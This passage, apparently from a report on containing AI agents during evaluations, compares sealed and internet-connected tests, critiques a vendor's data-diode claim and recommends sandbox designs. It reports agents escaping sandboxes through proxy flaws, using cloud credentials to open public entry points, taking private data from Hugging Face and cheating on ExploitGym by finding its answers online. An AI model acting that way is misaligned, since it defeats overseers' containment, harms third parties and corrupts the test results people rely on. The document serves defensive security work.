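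Lahav has a business interest in such tests, and Irregular's own misconfigurations had let models reach real targets. But the July incident gives the argument some support. OpenAI's agents gained control of a machine partly by retrieving and adapting attack code for a recently published flaw. A human attacker could have done the same, so a sealed test without such material could underestimate what a model can do with internet access.

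Much of that material can go into an offline mirror, however. Testers can import security tools, documentation and lists of known flaws before the test, then build imitation companies for the model to attack. AISI's December test on a simulated network showed that testers can learn a great deal about a model's abilities without letting it attack a real company. A mirror can't reproduce live services or people who respond to messages, and an imitation of them may leave out something important. Even so, testers shouldn't let a model practise deceiving people who haven't agreed to take part.

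An internet connection can also make a test's results misleading. ExploitGym was supposed to measure whether a model could find and exploit a flaw by itself. According to OpenAI, agents that got online found the test's paper and code, and most of them obtained the correct secret value by cheating. A high score on such a test might show only that the model is good at finding answers online.

Anthropic and AISI are closer in practice than talk of air gaps suggests. Anthropic seals its tests by default but allows exceptions. AISI, which had deliberately given agents open access, has tightened its internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. Testers could sensibly start with a sealed test and connect the model to the internet only for questions the sealed test can't answer. If the model shows dangerous ability offline, they may not need the riskier connected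 test.

### Could a diode have stopped the OpenAI breakout?

Dutta argues in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* that a diode-based design would have blocked the July attack "at every stage". Dutta is a product marketing manager at OPSWAT, which sells diodes, so the case probably favours them. The argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

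Dutta's starting claim, that software alone enforced the containment, is broadly right. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes Artifactory as the agents' "only permitted network egress", although some other OpenAI workloads could also use WebCache. Agents got through Artifactory by exploiting software flaws, and a link without a return fibre has no such flaws.

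Adding a diode to OpenAI's existing setup would not necessarily have been enough. Dutta's design calls for a "fully islanded environment with no physical path out", and that isolation provides most of the protection. OpenAI's sandboxes were virtual computers in the cloud, where customers normally can't control which fibres connect which machines. On July 19, agents used cloud credentials to create new public entry points without any change to the cabling. OpenAI would have needed separate hardware and either a way to run the model there or at least a tightly controlled link to the model.

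Dutta also assumes that the agents could still have had their packages. That is true of packages OpenAI imported in advance, but live package requests could not have worked. A diode pointing inwards from the internet to Artifactory would block Artifactory's requests, and one pointing outwards would block the files sent in response. Using one diode in each direction would allow requests again, but it would also restore a two-way path for the agents to attack.

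The internal registry Dutta proposes is therefore an offline mirror, not a safer version of the service OpenAI was running. A large mirror might have been enough for most tasks that only needed to install software. It would not have supplied the files agents were looking for in May, or replaced WebCache for tasks that needed live pages.

Results also have to leave the isolated network for the test to be useful, but a caption in Dutta's article says that diodes seal the model in "with no reverse path in either direction". OpenAI could have scored the answers inside and exported one bit for each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or only 113 bytes for a complete run. Staff could have read the much longer transcripts on the isolated network.

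The claim about "every stage" is the weakest part. Dutta lists three stages: escaping the sandbox, reaching an authoritative "golden copy" of the data, and taking data out. The test solutions the agents hoped to find and the private data they took were on Hugging Face's systems, which a diode around OpenAI's own data would not have protected. Hugging Face could hardly put its public service behind a one-way link, because its users both upload and download. The second and third stages would have failed only because the agents could not get online.

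Inside the island, OpenAI would still have needed separate read-only mirrors to stop agents leaving each other messages, and stronger isolation beneath the sandboxes.

A diode could have been part of a design that stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, but OPSWAT's article overstates the diode's role. An offline mirror on equally isolated hardware, filled from drives that never returned to the source side, would have stopped it too. The diode's advantage would have been frequent, automatic deliveries without a software boundary that agents could break. The September escape is better evidence for Dutta's general point, because by then the agent had an offline copy to use and a software filter still let it out.

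### Which design suits which risk

For ordinary coding, a caching proxy is usually a reasonable choice. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names prompt injection through the content an agent reads as the primary threat to coding agents. None of the four designs removes this threat, because the agent has to read the code it is working on. Long waits for packages would also weaken the case for using an agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that not deploying capable agents now means giving up so much that using them is the better choice, as long as the products are safe. Developers who had to wait a day for every library would probably turn the sandbox off.

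The proxy should hold back new releases for a week, give each sandbox its own read-only credential, and sit behind a firewall that lets it contact only the necessary registries. A small team with nobody to install urgent proxy updates may be better off giving sandboxes direct access to PyPI or npm, since an unpatched proxy can be worse than none. In that case, the sandbox allowlist should contain only the hosts needed for downloads, not the broad presets that many products offer.

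Sensitive data calls for a per-run offline mirror. For the manufacturer in the example, waiting until morning for imbalanced-learn would be easier to tolerate than losing its readings. The company should still examine the model connection before buying a diode. The training program needs all 50 GB of readings, but the model can work from code, error messages and summaries. Limiting what the sandbox sends to the harness to 100 MB a day would allow roughly 25 million tokens a day, and copying out the uncompressed dataset at that rate would take 500 days.

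A diode and guard make sense if a data leak would be too serious for the operator to rely on network rules, as with state secrets or the weights of a leading model. The agent's own model should then run on the isolated network as well. Otherwise, the operator has installed expensive hardware on the package path but still sends the agent's data to an outside provider over an ordinary connection.

Tests of hacking ability need the firmest barrier to the outside, because the agent may be better at finding flaws than the people who built the sandbox, and testers have often switched off the agent's safeguards. No package server in such a test should be connected to the internet. A prepared image or a per-run mirror on physically isolated hardware is better. The guard matters less here than for sensitive data, since a malicious package can do little harm in a disposable sandbox that holds no secrets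 and has no way out. Such a package could still distort the test's results, so testers should keep the hash checks.

Testers also know most of what they need in advance. If they import new material only once a month, single-use drives may work as well as a diode. When a package is missing, they can stop the test, add it to the next image and start again.
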